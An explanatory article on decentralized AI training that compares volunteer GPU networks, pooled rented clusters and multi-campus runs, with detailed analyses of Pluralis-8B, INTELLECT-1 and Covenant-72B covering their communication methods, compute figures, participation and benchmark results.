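# Volunteer Networks, Pooled Clusters and Multi-Campus Runs: What "Decentralized AI Training" Refers To and How Far Each Kind Could Reach

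## Three ways to train one model in many places

Decentralized training means training a single AI model on computers in several places that exchange their results over a network. Most large models are instead trained in one data centre, or a few neighbouring buildings, where very fast cables connect thousands of processors. Start-ups and hobbyists hope decentralized training will let them pool computing power that none of them could pay for alone. The largest developers are interested because they have trouble finding one site where the grid can deliver enough electricity.

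The term "decentralized training" covers very different arrangements because it requires only that the computers be in separate places. It applies to a few hundred people who lend their gaming PCs over home broadband. It also applies to a company that links its own data centres by private fibre, even if each one draws as much electricity as several hundred thousand households. The research organisation Epoch AI has written about both. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* is an engineering sketch of one company's run across 23 sites with ten gigawatts of power between them. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) covers projects that gather other people's hardware over the public internet. Other writers sometimes group the two together. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems, uses a single category for "multiple data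 centres, jurisdictions, or networked devices".

In a *volunteer network*, many independent people, paid or unpaid, contribute single GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation) or small machines over ordinary internet links. *Pooled clusters* are servers or whole clusters that several organisations rent or own and combine for one run. In a *multi-campus run*, one developer trains one model across several of its own data centres, usually over dedicated fibre. How far each arrangement can go depends largely on what the machines have to send one another.

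### What the machines exchange

A language model can be treated as a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run starts with random values and improves them in small steps. At each step, the software feeds the model a batch of text and compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that follows. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. The software shifts the parameters slightly in that direction and takes the next batch. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through roughly 235,000 of these updates.

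A single GPU would take too long to do this and lacks the memory for a large model, so developers split the work across many. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which each GPU, or group of GPUs, keeps a full copy of the model (a replica) and processes its own share of the batch. Because each replica processes different text, it computes a different gradient, and the replicas would diverge if each applied only its own. They therefore exchange gradients, average them, and all apply the same update. This exchange is called synchronisation, and in conventional training it happens at every step.

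The exchange is large because a gradient holds one number per parameter. Links inside a data centre are fast enough to handle it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links within a server and tens for links between servers. Home connections are much slower. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical consumer upload speed, at which one synchronisation of a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

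Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give a smaller example that also shows how to reduce the time lost to synchronisation. Suppose a batch takes four seconds to process and a synchronisation over the internet takes sixty. If the replicas synchronise after every batch, they compute for 4 seconds out of every 64, or 6.25% of the time. If they synchronise once in 500 batches, they compute for 2,000 seconds out of 2,060, which is over 97%. Methods that synchronise rarely, or that heavily compress what they send, are called low-communication training. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. However, the replicas drift apart between synchronisations, so 500 batches processed this way may improve the model less than 500 batches synchronised after every batch, and how much less has to be found by experiment.

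Pipeline parallelism splits the model across machines instead of the data. A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, and consecutive layers can be placed on different machines as the stages of a pipeline. The first stage passes its intermediate results (activations) to the second, and so on to the last, which computes the error. Gradients then travel back along the same route. No machine has to hold the entire model. At two bytes each, 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes, several times the memory of a gaming card, and training needs more memory for its working data. People who lend single consumer GPUs must therefore either split the model into stages or train a small one, while a data-centre server with eight GPUs can hold a full replica of a model that size.

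Pipeline parallelism requires more frequent communication. Activations cross each stage boundary for every microbatch, the small portion of a batch that a machine handles at one time, and Avraham and colleagues estimate the uncompressed volume at hundreds of megabits each time. Delay also matters, because a round trip takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds over the internet, compared with a few microseconds inside a data centre. Tensor parallelism, which splits the individual matrix multiplications within a layer, needs so much communication that developers generally keep it inside one server.

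### How much arithmetic, and how fast

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations that hardware performs in a second. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

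*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to compute the gradient. The other way starts from the hardware:

*C* = number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s of each × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation, or MFU (model FLOP utilisation), is the share of the hardware's rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range, because GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for the result of an earlier calculation. For example, the first formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. That is about 6% off a more detailed count. Meta trained the model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, each with a rated speed of about 10¹⁵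 FLOP/s. Assuming 40% utilisation, the second formula gives a run of 67 days. A single H100 would need some 3,000 years. A frontier run is one at the scale of the most capable models of its time, and Llama 3.1 was a frontier run or close to one.

Reports on decentralized runs often also give "compute utilisation", the share of time the machines spend computing rather than communicating, which readers can easily mistake for MFU. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives both figures for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained on servers on three continents. With nodes spread across the globe, compute utilisation was 83% and MFU was about 36%. MFU without any communication was 43%, so distance slowed the run by about a sixth. The rest of the gap to 100% is ordinary inefficiency that GPUs also show inside a single building.

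### Owner, node, link and admission

The three arrangements differ in who owns the hardware, how large each node is, what link joins the nodes, and who admits and coordinates the participants. A node, or peer, is one participant's unit of hardware in a run.

| | Owner of the hardware | Size of one node | Link between nodes | Admission and coordination | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer network** | Many independent people | A single GPU or small machine | Ordinary internet, often a home connection | Usually an organiser's software, which tests machines and assigns them work | Pluralis Research's Pluralis-8B |
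| **Pooled clusters** | Several organisations, as owners or tenants | From an eight-GPU server to a whole cluster | Ordinary internet or leased lines | An organiser with a list of approved participants, or a system that scores all comers | Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, Covenant AI's Covenant-72B |
| **Multi-campus run** | One developer, sometimes through a cloud partner | A data centre | Usually dedicated fibre | The developer itself | OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Google's Gemini models |

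The rows differ greatly in the size of each site and the speed of the connections between sites. Pluralis-8B accepted a worker with one GPU and a connection of 200 megabits per second. In INTELLECT-1, a node was a server with eight H100s, and the connections between nodes ran from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. The smallest site in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design would hold about 110,000 GPUs, and neighbouring sites would be connected at six petabits per second, thirty million times the Pluralis minimum. That is more than 50 gigabits per second for each GPU at the smallest site. The design has not been built, but sites of this size exist. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

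The answers to the four questions do not always match. INTELLECT-1 resembles a volunteer network in who contributed, since its thirty sponsors included individuals as well as companies, but it belongs with the pooled clusters because of its nodes and links. An individual who sponsors an eight-GPU server in a data centre provides a node and a link that hardly any home has, and these determine how large a model the run can train and how quickly. Pluralis-8B is mixed in another way. Most of its contributors' nodes were consumer GPUs, but Pluralis ran the first and last stages of the model on its own cloud machines.

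### Two-way splits and the case they lose

Most writers who have tried to classify the subject have divided it in two. "Distributed training" was once a technical term for any run on several GPUs, but it stopped being useful because every large run now fits that description. Kryś and colleagues, writing for policymakers, proposed to keep the term for training across physically distant sites with a central entity in charge, and to use "decentralised training" for runs on community-provided hardware without a central coordinator. They also sorted runs in a grid by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations. Their examples are xAI's Grok 3 for one party in one place, GPT-4.5 for one party in many places, and INTELLECT-1 for many parties in many places. The square for many parties in one place contains a question mark.

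The distinction is real, and the motives differ too. Power constraints push large companies towards several sites, whereas the slides that Kryś and colleagues prepared for their paper describe the motives of the community projects as mainly "ideological", meaning open source and resistance to the concentration of power. But the definitions and the grid do not quite agree. INTELLECT-1 gets its square in the grid because it had many contributors, but it also had a coordinator. Prime Intellect organised the run, every node sat on one private network, and each sent a signal every two seconds to a master record, whose software dropped any node that stayed silent for six seconds. By the written definition, this looks much more like distributed training. The category is awkward to use because none of its members yet has the defining feature. Kryś and colleagues more or less concede this, since they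 write that no training protocol has yet become fully decentralised, and their slides mark the absence of a coordinator as "to be achieved".

Epoch AI separates hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centres and can lay their own fibre, from "thousands of small datacenters, or individual consumers" who pool spare capacity over the internet. The second group includes both pooled clusters and gaming PCs, which have little in common technically. Epoch AI calculates that at 60 megabits per second, the largest model that plain data parallelism could synchronise within ten minutes has about 600 million parameters. With INTELLECT-1's connections, the same formula gives a limit between roughly 5 and 37 billion. Both are limits on "training over the internet", but applying the first to rented servers would underestimate their limit by a factor of up to about sixty.

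*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research literature, classifies training runs by who is behind them. Its "community-driven" group covers researchers' own servers, rented cloud machines and volunteers' computers, and its "organizational" group covers technology giants and governments. The community-driven work it lists therefore ranges from a collaboration on 91 assorted devices to a DiLoCo experiment on eight nodes, each with sixteen A100 data-centre GPUs. The classification ignores the network connection between sites, which makes the survey's figures less useful. For example, Dong and colleagues write that bandwidth between an organisation's distant clusters can fall to hundreds of megabits per second. That is about what Pluralis asked of a home connection, and it is a poor guide to the bandwidth of a company with its own fibre.

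Suppose three national laboratories agree to link their clusters for one training run, over leased lines and under a joint office. On the grid, they count as decentralised because they are many parties in many places. Under the definitions printed beside the grid, they count as distributed because they have a central coordinator. In the survey's terms they are organizational, because governments back them. In Epoch AI's terms they are not hyperscalers, but they do not quite train over the internet either. Each label follows from a reasonable criterion, but none of them indicates how large the nodes are or how fast the links are. Kryś and colleagues come close to identifying this gap. Their slides list the smallest useful unit of compute for decentralised training as an open question, and their paper calls for an estimate of the computing power in consumer GPUs and in small and medium-sized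 clusters.

### "Permissionless", "over the internet" and "decentralized"

"Permissionless", "over the internet" and "decentralized" describe separate properties, though announcements of new runs tend to use them together as if one implied the others. "Permissionless" means that anyone who meets the technical conditions may join, without an organiser first putting them on a list. "Over the internet" describes how the machines are connected. "Decentralized" describes who controls the run, when it means more than that the hardware is scattered.

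*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) separates the first two ways when it compares its model with earlier ones. It classes INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the start-up Nous Research, as trained over the internet but not permissionless, because the organisers chose the participants. It classes Covenant-72B as both. Anyone with a suitable server could join that run, but each peer was required to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which ruled out most of the general public. A validator scored the contributions and accepted at most twenty in each round.

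Pluralis-8B had a far lower hardware requirement, but a single service, the Authorizer, still controlled which machines could join. It could check that a machine was fast enough, ran unmodified software and was reachable by its peers. It then issued a short-lived credential, which the operator could decline to renew. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless but also write that "this run was not decentralized", because it needed particular nodes that belonged to Pluralis. The two descriptions are compatible. Kryś and colleagues apply a stricter standard, describing peer-to-peer networks that new nodes enter without approval from any central authority. Under that standard, the Authorizer's credential counts as a permission.

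*Defining Decentralization* (2026) offers a general method for such cases, which is to count the independent centres separately for each part of a system and each aspect of that part, rather than give the whole system one label. Its example is federated learning, in which participants train on their own private data and send only model updates to a server. With four participants, data ownership and authority over training each have four centres, but authority over merging the updates has one, so the system is partially decentralized. Pluralis-8B is similar, with hundreds of contributed nodes and one gatekeeper. A multi-campus run has one centre each for ownership, admission and control, however many sites it spans.

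## Runs on GPUs contributed by individuals

People lent their PCs to science long before anyone trained a large language model. Folding@home, for example, uses home computers to simulate proteins. Model training is harder to spread across home computers because they have to keep exchanging results. DeDLOC, which BigDATAwire (2021) reported on, was an early system that did this. One of DeDLOC's creators spoke of joining a run with GPUs at home. The system averaged gradients across participants, who each held a full copy of the model. Its creators used it to pretrain a language model with 40 participants, and said it could handle models with hundreds of millions of parameters and potentially larger ones.

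In 2026 the start-up Pluralis Research trained a model more than ten times that size, the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B, by giving each participant only part of it. The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June, processed 500 billion tokens and used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/1,200 of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1. It involved 330 contributor nodes, though never many more than 60 at once. It appears to be the largest run of its kind so far, and Avraham and colleagues documented it in enough detail to estimate the contributors' share of the work.

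### How Pluralis-8B divided and routed the work

The model has 32 transformer blocks, which are groups of layers with the same structure. Agora, the training software, arranges them in a pipeline of seven stages. The first stage has six blocks and the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. The five middle stages have four blocks each. The last has six blocks and the output layer, which scores some 128,000 possible next tokens. A *worker* is a machine with a GPU that holds one stage, and several workers hold copies of the same stage. Separate programs called *trainers*, which need no GPU, send the work from stage to stage. About 745 trainers ran at once, each handling one sequence of 4,096 tokens at a time.

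A sequence passes through the pipeline as follows:

1. The trainer checks which workers are online. Every worker posts a notice in a directory that the machines keep jointly (a distributed hash table) and renews it every 30 seconds. If a worker disappears, its notice expires and the trainers drop it from their lists.
2. The trainer sends the sequence to a first-stage worker, choosing the one with the least work so far relative to its measured speed. The worker sends back its activations.
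3. The trainer saves a copy of the activations and sends them to a worker in the second stage. This continues until the last stage computes the error. If a worker fails to respond, the trainer stops using it for a while and tries again elsewhere.
4. Gradients travel back through the same workers in reverse order. Each worker repeats its part of the forward calculation from the trainer's saved copy, so it does not need to store anything about the sequence in the meantime.

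When a worker leaves, the run therefore loses only the sequence that worker was processing and the gradients it had accumulated since the last update. Other replicas of its stage process the later sequences.

When the workers in a stage have together processed 2,048 sequences, each one updates its own replica. To limit drift between replicas, the workers average a different 5% of their parameters after every 20 updates, while training continues. Agora also compresses the activations about a hundredfold. Without compression, one sequence would take more than three seconds to cross each stage boundary at the minimum permitted connection speed.

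If a contributor drops out during averaging, the others finish without its values. Losing a machine that computes the averages would do more damage, because every replica in the stage would miss part of the round. Pluralis computed the averages only on its own machines.

Adding a worker takes longer than handling a departure. A new worker downloads a saved copy of its stage, which is already out of date by the time the worker is ready. For 400 updates it only receives averages, and for another 100 it processes sequences without influencing the other replicas. At the run's pace of about 50 seconds per update, the two phases last nearly seven hours. A PC available only overnight would spend most of the night catching up and would have to start again the next evening. The design is therefore much better suited to machines that stay on for days than to the idle hours of a home computer.

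### Speed and loss

Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting repeat visits. Throughput still stayed near 170,000 tokens per second except for two short drops, one when a middle stage lost much of its computing power and the other when too few trainers were running.

Some of this stability came from spare capacity. A pipeline is only as fast as its slowest stage, which in this run was the last one, on Pluralis's own machines. Pluralis deliberately gave the middle stages more GPUs than they needed. Those GPUs were busy a little under half the time on average, compared with 81% to 87% in the first and last stages, so a contributor could usually leave without slowing the run.

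Avraham and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the tokens processed per second by the combined rated speed of all the GPUs. They got 4.2 tokens per second for each TFLOP/s (a trillion FLOP per second), which is 63% of the figure for training Llama 3.1 8B on H100s in a single cluster. The run's public dashboard lists that baseline as 6.74. At the baseline efficiency, about 25 H100s in one place, or roughly three INTELLECT-1 nodes, would have matched the throughput of Pluralis-8B.

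The training loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, ended at 2.41. It ran slightly above the loss of a reference model that Pluralis trained on a dedicated cluster. The reference used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison isolates the effect of uneven and unreliable machines and does not measure any harm the compression itself may have done. The reference covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 updates, and the worst disruption came later, around update 40,000, when many contributors left at the same time. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand updates without intervention. This is good evidence that the run could survive such an exit, but it does not show how much the exit set back the training.

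The final figure is also hard to compare with those of finished models. Developers normally shrink the updates gradually over a run, and much of the late improvement comes as the updates get small. Pluralis had planned this reduction over 154,900 updates, or about 1.3 trillion tokens, but stopped at 60,000 updates. The same arrangement could probably have produced a better model if the run had continued.

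### How much of the work contributors did

Pluralis ran the first 5,000 updates alone, with eight machines in every stage. It then opened the middle stages to the public but kept four machines of its own in each. Pluralis continued to run the first and last stages alone, with eight machines in the first and sixteen in the last.

Avraham and colleagues give the combined rated speed and the utilisation of each stage between updates 20,000 and 30,000. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure for the useful arithmetic:

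| | Machines | Rated TFLOP/s | Utilisation (MFU) | Useful TFLOP/s (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage** | Pluralis only | 4,030 | 38.9% | 1,570 |
| **Five middle stages** | Pluralis and contributors | 27,658 | about 20% | 5,590 |
| **Last stage** | Pluralis only | 8,061 | 36.0% | 2,900 |

The first and last stages had 12,091 of the 39,749 rated TFLOP/s, or about 30%. Pluralis's machines in those two stages averaged 504 TFLOP/s each. If its 20 middle-stage machines were as fast, they supplied another 10,100 TFLOP/s, which brings Pluralis's share of the total to about 56%. The dashboard gives this assumption some support. Around the time of the public opening, it showed Pluralis supplying 92% of 28,420 TFLOP/s, equivalent to 52 machines at 504 TFLOP/s each, and Pluralis had been running 56 until then. The 92% doesn't indicate Pluralis's share during the rest of the run, because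 contributors had only begun to arrive.

Rated speed understates Pluralis's share of the work because its own two stages made better use of their GPUs, doing about 44% of the useful arithmetic with 30% of the capacity. If we again assume that Pluralis's middle-stage machines were as fast as its others, and also that they were no busier than the contributors' machines beside them, Pluralis did about 65% of the arithmetic while the run was open to the public. Over the whole run, including the first 5,000 updates, contributors then did about a third of the work, roughly what a single server with eight H100s could have done in the same 40 days.

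Contributors also depended on Pluralis for the trainers, the averaging, the saved copies of the model and admission to the run. Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and stored copies of every stage, so it could have assembled the complete model at any time. The claim that no single party in Agora ever possesses the full model therefore holds only for the contributors, who each held one stage.

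Pluralis-8B is strong evidence that strangers' machines can do useful work in a long training run, since contributors supplied most of the capacity in stages that held 20 of the model's 32 blocks. It is much weaker evidence that contributors could have carried out the run without the operator, because Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages and computed the averages. Pluralis would still have had a working but slower pipeline if every contributor had left.

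### Home computers or rented servers

Avraham and colleagues describe the contributed hardware as mostly consumer GPUs. That is accurate for the cards, but a gaming card could be in a rented server or under someone's desk. Of the contributor nodes, 55% had a gaming card (an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090), 22% had a data-centre card (the L40S), and the rest had workstation cards. The mix changed during the run, and by late June the L40S was the most common model, with 35% of the machines online, while the RTX 4090 had fallen from 32% to 9%.

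The other components look even less like those of a home PC. Half of the contributor nodes had at least 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory (RAM), and the minimum for admission was 80. A gaming PC typically has 16 to 64. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second and the fastest node had 7.7 gigabits, well beyond most home connections.

Pluralis encourages people to rent GPUs. Its *Requirements* suggests half a dozen cloud providers and marketplaces to anyone without a suitable machine, and its *Cloud Options* lists the cheapest adequate GPU at each. The joining guide, *Agora Client*, shows complete beginners how to rent an RTX 4090 on Vast.ai, a marketplace for GPU time, from opening an account to ending the rental. It warns that a "residential-grade uplink is not enough".

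Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the runs as a mixture of home GPUs, cloud instances and machines from small operators on marketplaces, but gives no proportions. Judging by the memory figures, at least half of the nodes in Pluralis-8B were probably hosted servers. This estimate is uncertain because a few enthusiasts own workstations with that much memory, and it could be somewhat off in either direction. Even so, home PCs are unlikely to have supplied most of the contributed computing power.

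The distinction matters because the usual argument for volunteer training is that it uses idle hardware. A gaming PC that would otherwise be switched off adds to the computing power available for AI, and its owner pays only for electricity. A rented GPU was already on the market, and somebody pays the market price for every hour. Some of the hosts on Vast.ai may be individuals renting out their own machines, in which case an individual's GPU did take part in the run, but a different person entered it and paid for its time.

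Location also limited which machines could join the run, even though it took place over the internet. Agora required a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds to the other machines, which were in North America. The joining guide tells people to rent machines there because the admission check routinely rejects those elsewhere.

### What the queue shows about supply

Pluralis allowed about 60 contributors at a time and reached that number within two days. Over the whole run, 612 distinct clients, counted by IP address, tried to join. Pluralis admitted 208, 106 of them more than once. There are more contributor nodes (330) than admitted clients because one address can have several GPUs behind it.

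The log also contains 3.3 million requests to join. The system refused 99.98% of them, and in 89% of refusals the reason was that the run was full. The number of requests is a poor measure of interest because the clients' software repeated them so often that, on a typical day, only tens of active clients produced about 100,000 entries.

The operator therefore chose the size of the contributor fleet, and the figure of 60 is little guide to how many machines people would have offered. The figure of 612 is a total over about five weeks, and nothing in the log indicates that 612 machines were ever available at once. With 60 nodes in the run and tens of clients asking to join on a given day, Pluralis could perhaps have doubled the fleet, but there is no sign that thousands of machines were waiting.

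Many people in the queue were not very committed, either. Those who never got in stopped trying after a median of eight minutes, and a quarter of them stopped after a single request. Those who got in had typically waited almost six hours. The count of addresses may be too high, because a new rental usually comes with a new address, or too low, because several GPUs in one household or server can share an address.

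On the other hand, looser rules would have brought in more hardware. Pluralis turned away all data-centre GPUs except the L40S, partly to test Agora under difficult conditions, and it required 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, which most gaming cards lack. A 40-day log is also too short to show how long people would keep paying for rented GPUs. A much larger supply could therefore exist, but the queue is not evidence for it.

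More contributors would not have made this run much faster. They could join only the middle stages, which already had spare capacity. Pluralis could have added its own machines to the last stage but chose not to. The more replicas a stage has, the more likely some are to miss a round of averaging, and the further the replicas drift apart. The limit on numbers therefore came partly from the training method.

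### Larger models and later runs

Avraham and colleagues argue that a method like theirs should work better as models grow. If the lists of numbers that pass between layers become twice as long, the traffic between stages doubles, but the arithmetic within each stage roughly quadruples. Each worker then has more time to send its results before it falls behind. The calculation is sound for bandwidth and delay on individual links, but a larger model also requires either more memory on each machine or more stages. With more stages, every sequence makes more trips through a trainer, and the shared directory has more machines to track. In Pluralis-8B, directory operations already took nine to ten times as long once contributors had joined, although they settled down later.

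Pluralis changed both parts of the system for its next run, Pluralis-13B, in September 2026. According to Pluralis, a separate metadata store now coordinates the machines, and the workers pass activations directly to one another. The run processed 62.4 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as Pluralis-8B. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, it took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a fifth of the earlier run's total by the same rule. It exceeded Pluralis-8B only in parameter count, and Pluralis calls it a systems test. It was larger than the company's first public run, Node0-7.5B, which processed 36.6 billion tokens in 2025, but Pluralis-8B remains the main evidence on how long such a run can last.

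CrowdGPT, a smaller project still at an early stage in December 2026, has gone back to the older approach in which every participant downloads the whole model. The model card for *Crowd-v1* gives its size as 658 million parameters. (One line has 502 million, but the listed dimensions multiply out to the larger number.) Crowd-v1 is in the same size range as DeDLOC's model in 2021 and close to Epoch AI's limit of about 600 million for plain data parallelism over a home connection. Five years of faster gaming cards have not changed that limit much, because it depends on upload speed.

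Crowd-v1 comes with random weights for participants to train, so it cannot yet show what home PCs can achieve together. The only indication of participation on its model card is 712 downloads in a month. Some people who downloaded it may never have run the software, and others may have used it on several machines.

Individuals' computers may have an easier role after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and software then adjusts the model according to how well the attempts went. Producing the attempts often takes more than 90% of the time, and the machines that do it don't need to exchange gradients with one another. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes an experiment in which scattered Macs produced the attempts while one B200, a data-centre GPU on another continent, did all the training. The model's success rate on biomedical questions rose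 from 29% to 63%. But the experiment started with an existing model, so it has little bearing on how large a model volunteers could train from scratch.

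## Runs on pooled rented servers and national clusters

The largest known pretraining run over the public internet, by compute, is Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI reported in March 2026. It used about fifteen times as much compute as Pluralis-8B, although only about twenty peers contributed at a time, a third as many as in the Pluralis run. Each peer had at least eight B200s, so it could hold a full copy of the 72-billion-parameter model and train independently for twenty minutes before exchanging anything.

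### How a round of Covenant-72B worked

The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them web text, in some 6,200 rounds. Each round went as follows:

1. Every peer starts with the same model and processes 30 batches of its own text, each with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens. It has 20 minutes for this.
2. The peer works out how much each parameter has changed. It keeps only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 and rounds them to two bits each, a method called SparseLoCo. It saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes.
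3. The peer uploads the compressed update to its own storage space at the cloud company Cloudflare.
4. A program called a validator selects up to 20 updates. All peers download them, average them and apply the result, so everyone begins the next round with the same model again.

The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the machines spent 94.5% of their time computing. Lidin and colleagues report this time for connections of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but the exchange would take much longer at those speeds. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so a peer that fetches 19 of them downloads 38 gigabytes. That takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, and finishing in 70 seconds requires more than 4 gigabits per second. The most likely explanation is a mix-up of units, since 500 mega*bytes* per second would give about the right time. If so, the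 peers had ordinary data-centre connections, which are much faster than most homes have.

An average of 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of them. Covenant AI kept more peers active than it needed so that a replacement was ready whenever one dropped out. As a result, about 30% of the submitted updates went unused, which the 94.5% figure does not reflect. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run. This count relies on blockchain identities, which can change hands, so the true number may be higher.

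Participation was also lower than Covenant AI had planned, so the company needed more rounds than expected to get through the text. It therefore had to pause the scheduled shrinking of the updates for 13,500 batches in the middle of the run.

### How Gauntlet scores and pays peers

Anyone could submit an update to Covenant-72B, including people who had done no work or wanted to damage the model. Gauntlet, the system for dealing with this, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of Gauntlet on a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

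Gauntlet mainly judges an update by whether it improves the model. The validator measures the model's error on a small sample of text, applies one peer's update alone, and measures the error again:

*score* = *L*(*θ*) − *L*(*θ* − *βΔ*)

Here *θ* stands for the current parameters, *Δ* for the peer's update, *L* for the error and *β* for a small factor that scales the update down. A useful update gives a positive score. The validator has time to test only a few peers in each round (five in the 2025 run), and a peer's score can vary widely between rounds. Gauntlet therefore uses only the tested peers' ranking by score. It treats each round as a match and gives every peer a rating that changes with its results, much like a chess rating.

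A peer could earn a good rating by copying someone else's update, so Gauntlet also tests whether each peer did the work. It assigns each peer its own text for the round and compares the improvement on that text with the improvement on random text. A peer that trained on its assigned text should do better on it more often than not, while a copier should show no consistent difference. Gauntlet keeps a running average of these comparisons and multiplies the rating by it. It also runs quick checks on whether an update arrived on time, has the right format and comes from an up-to-date copy of the model. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter.

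The validator divides the reward in proportion to the square of each peer's margin over the lowest score. A peer 3 points above the lowest score therefore earns nine times as much as a peer 1 point above it. Squaring is meant to get someone with ten GPUs to run them as one strong peer instead of registering ten weak ones. The formula therefore favours large machines even without a minimum requirement.

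The 2025 test had no such requirement, and the software provided to participants could run on a single H100. The finished model scored within half a point of a conventionally trained one on three benchmarks. However, the peers could process as much text as they liked. They processed an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens in total, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model, so the result is weak evidence about efficiency.

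Gauntlet has known weaknesses. A peer could send harmful updates that the tests miss, or send a single very bad one before its score falls. Rescaling the updates to similar sizes limits the damage any one update can do. The 2025 version also relied on a single validator, the one with the most tokens at stake, for both the list of accepted peers and the saved copies of the model.

For Covenant-72B, the hardware requirement excluded far more people than the scoring did. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz writes that a server with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour and that "almost no one can join". Cruz works on a rival training system, but the objection is fair. At that price, keeping 24 peers running for the run's three months would cost about $2.6 million.

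### Total compute and speed

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives the size of the run:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about one-eightieth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1.

The run's speed can be calculated from the batch figures. In one round a peer processes 30 × 192 × 2,048 tokens, or 11.8 million, so 20 peers process 236 million. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 72 billion parameters needs 1.02 × 10²⁰ FLOP per round. A round lasts 1,270 seconds including the exchange, so the sustained rate is about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each of the 160 B200s, or roughly 22% of their rated 16-bit speed, which is low but plausible. The average over the whole run was between 6 and 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s because most rounds had fewer than 20 contributors.

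In December 2025, while the run was under way, Epoch AI put the network's "effective throughput" at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, eleven times as high, without explaining how it got the figure. The network cannot have trained the model at that speed, because the run would have taken six days, and its 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes add up to 91 days.

Epoch AI may have used the hardware's rated speed. The B200s of 24.4 active peers are rated at a combined total of about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, very close to the published figure. This is a guess, but another passage in the same article also supports the lower rate. Epoch AI writes there that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and the 30-fold figure seems to come from Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing that peak by 30 gives about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

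The choice of figure changes how far the network appears to be from the frontier. Epoch AI compared the network's 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for one of the largest data centres and concluded that the network was about 300 times smaller. Using the rate from the batch figures, it was nearly 4,000 times smaller.

### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in single clusters, LLM360 K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and with two earlier models trained over the internet. The table shows three of the seven benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and HellaSwag has everyday descriptions that the model must continue sensibly. The compute column again uses the rule of six.

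| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INTELLECT-1** | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| **Consilience 40B** | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| **Covenant-72B** | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| **LLM360 K2** | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
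| **LLaMA-2-70B** | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven benchmarks and beat LLaMA-2-70B on two. Lidin and colleagues call it "broadly competitive" with both, which seems right. They add that the comparison is not fully controlled because the models differ in data, training recipes and number of tokens.

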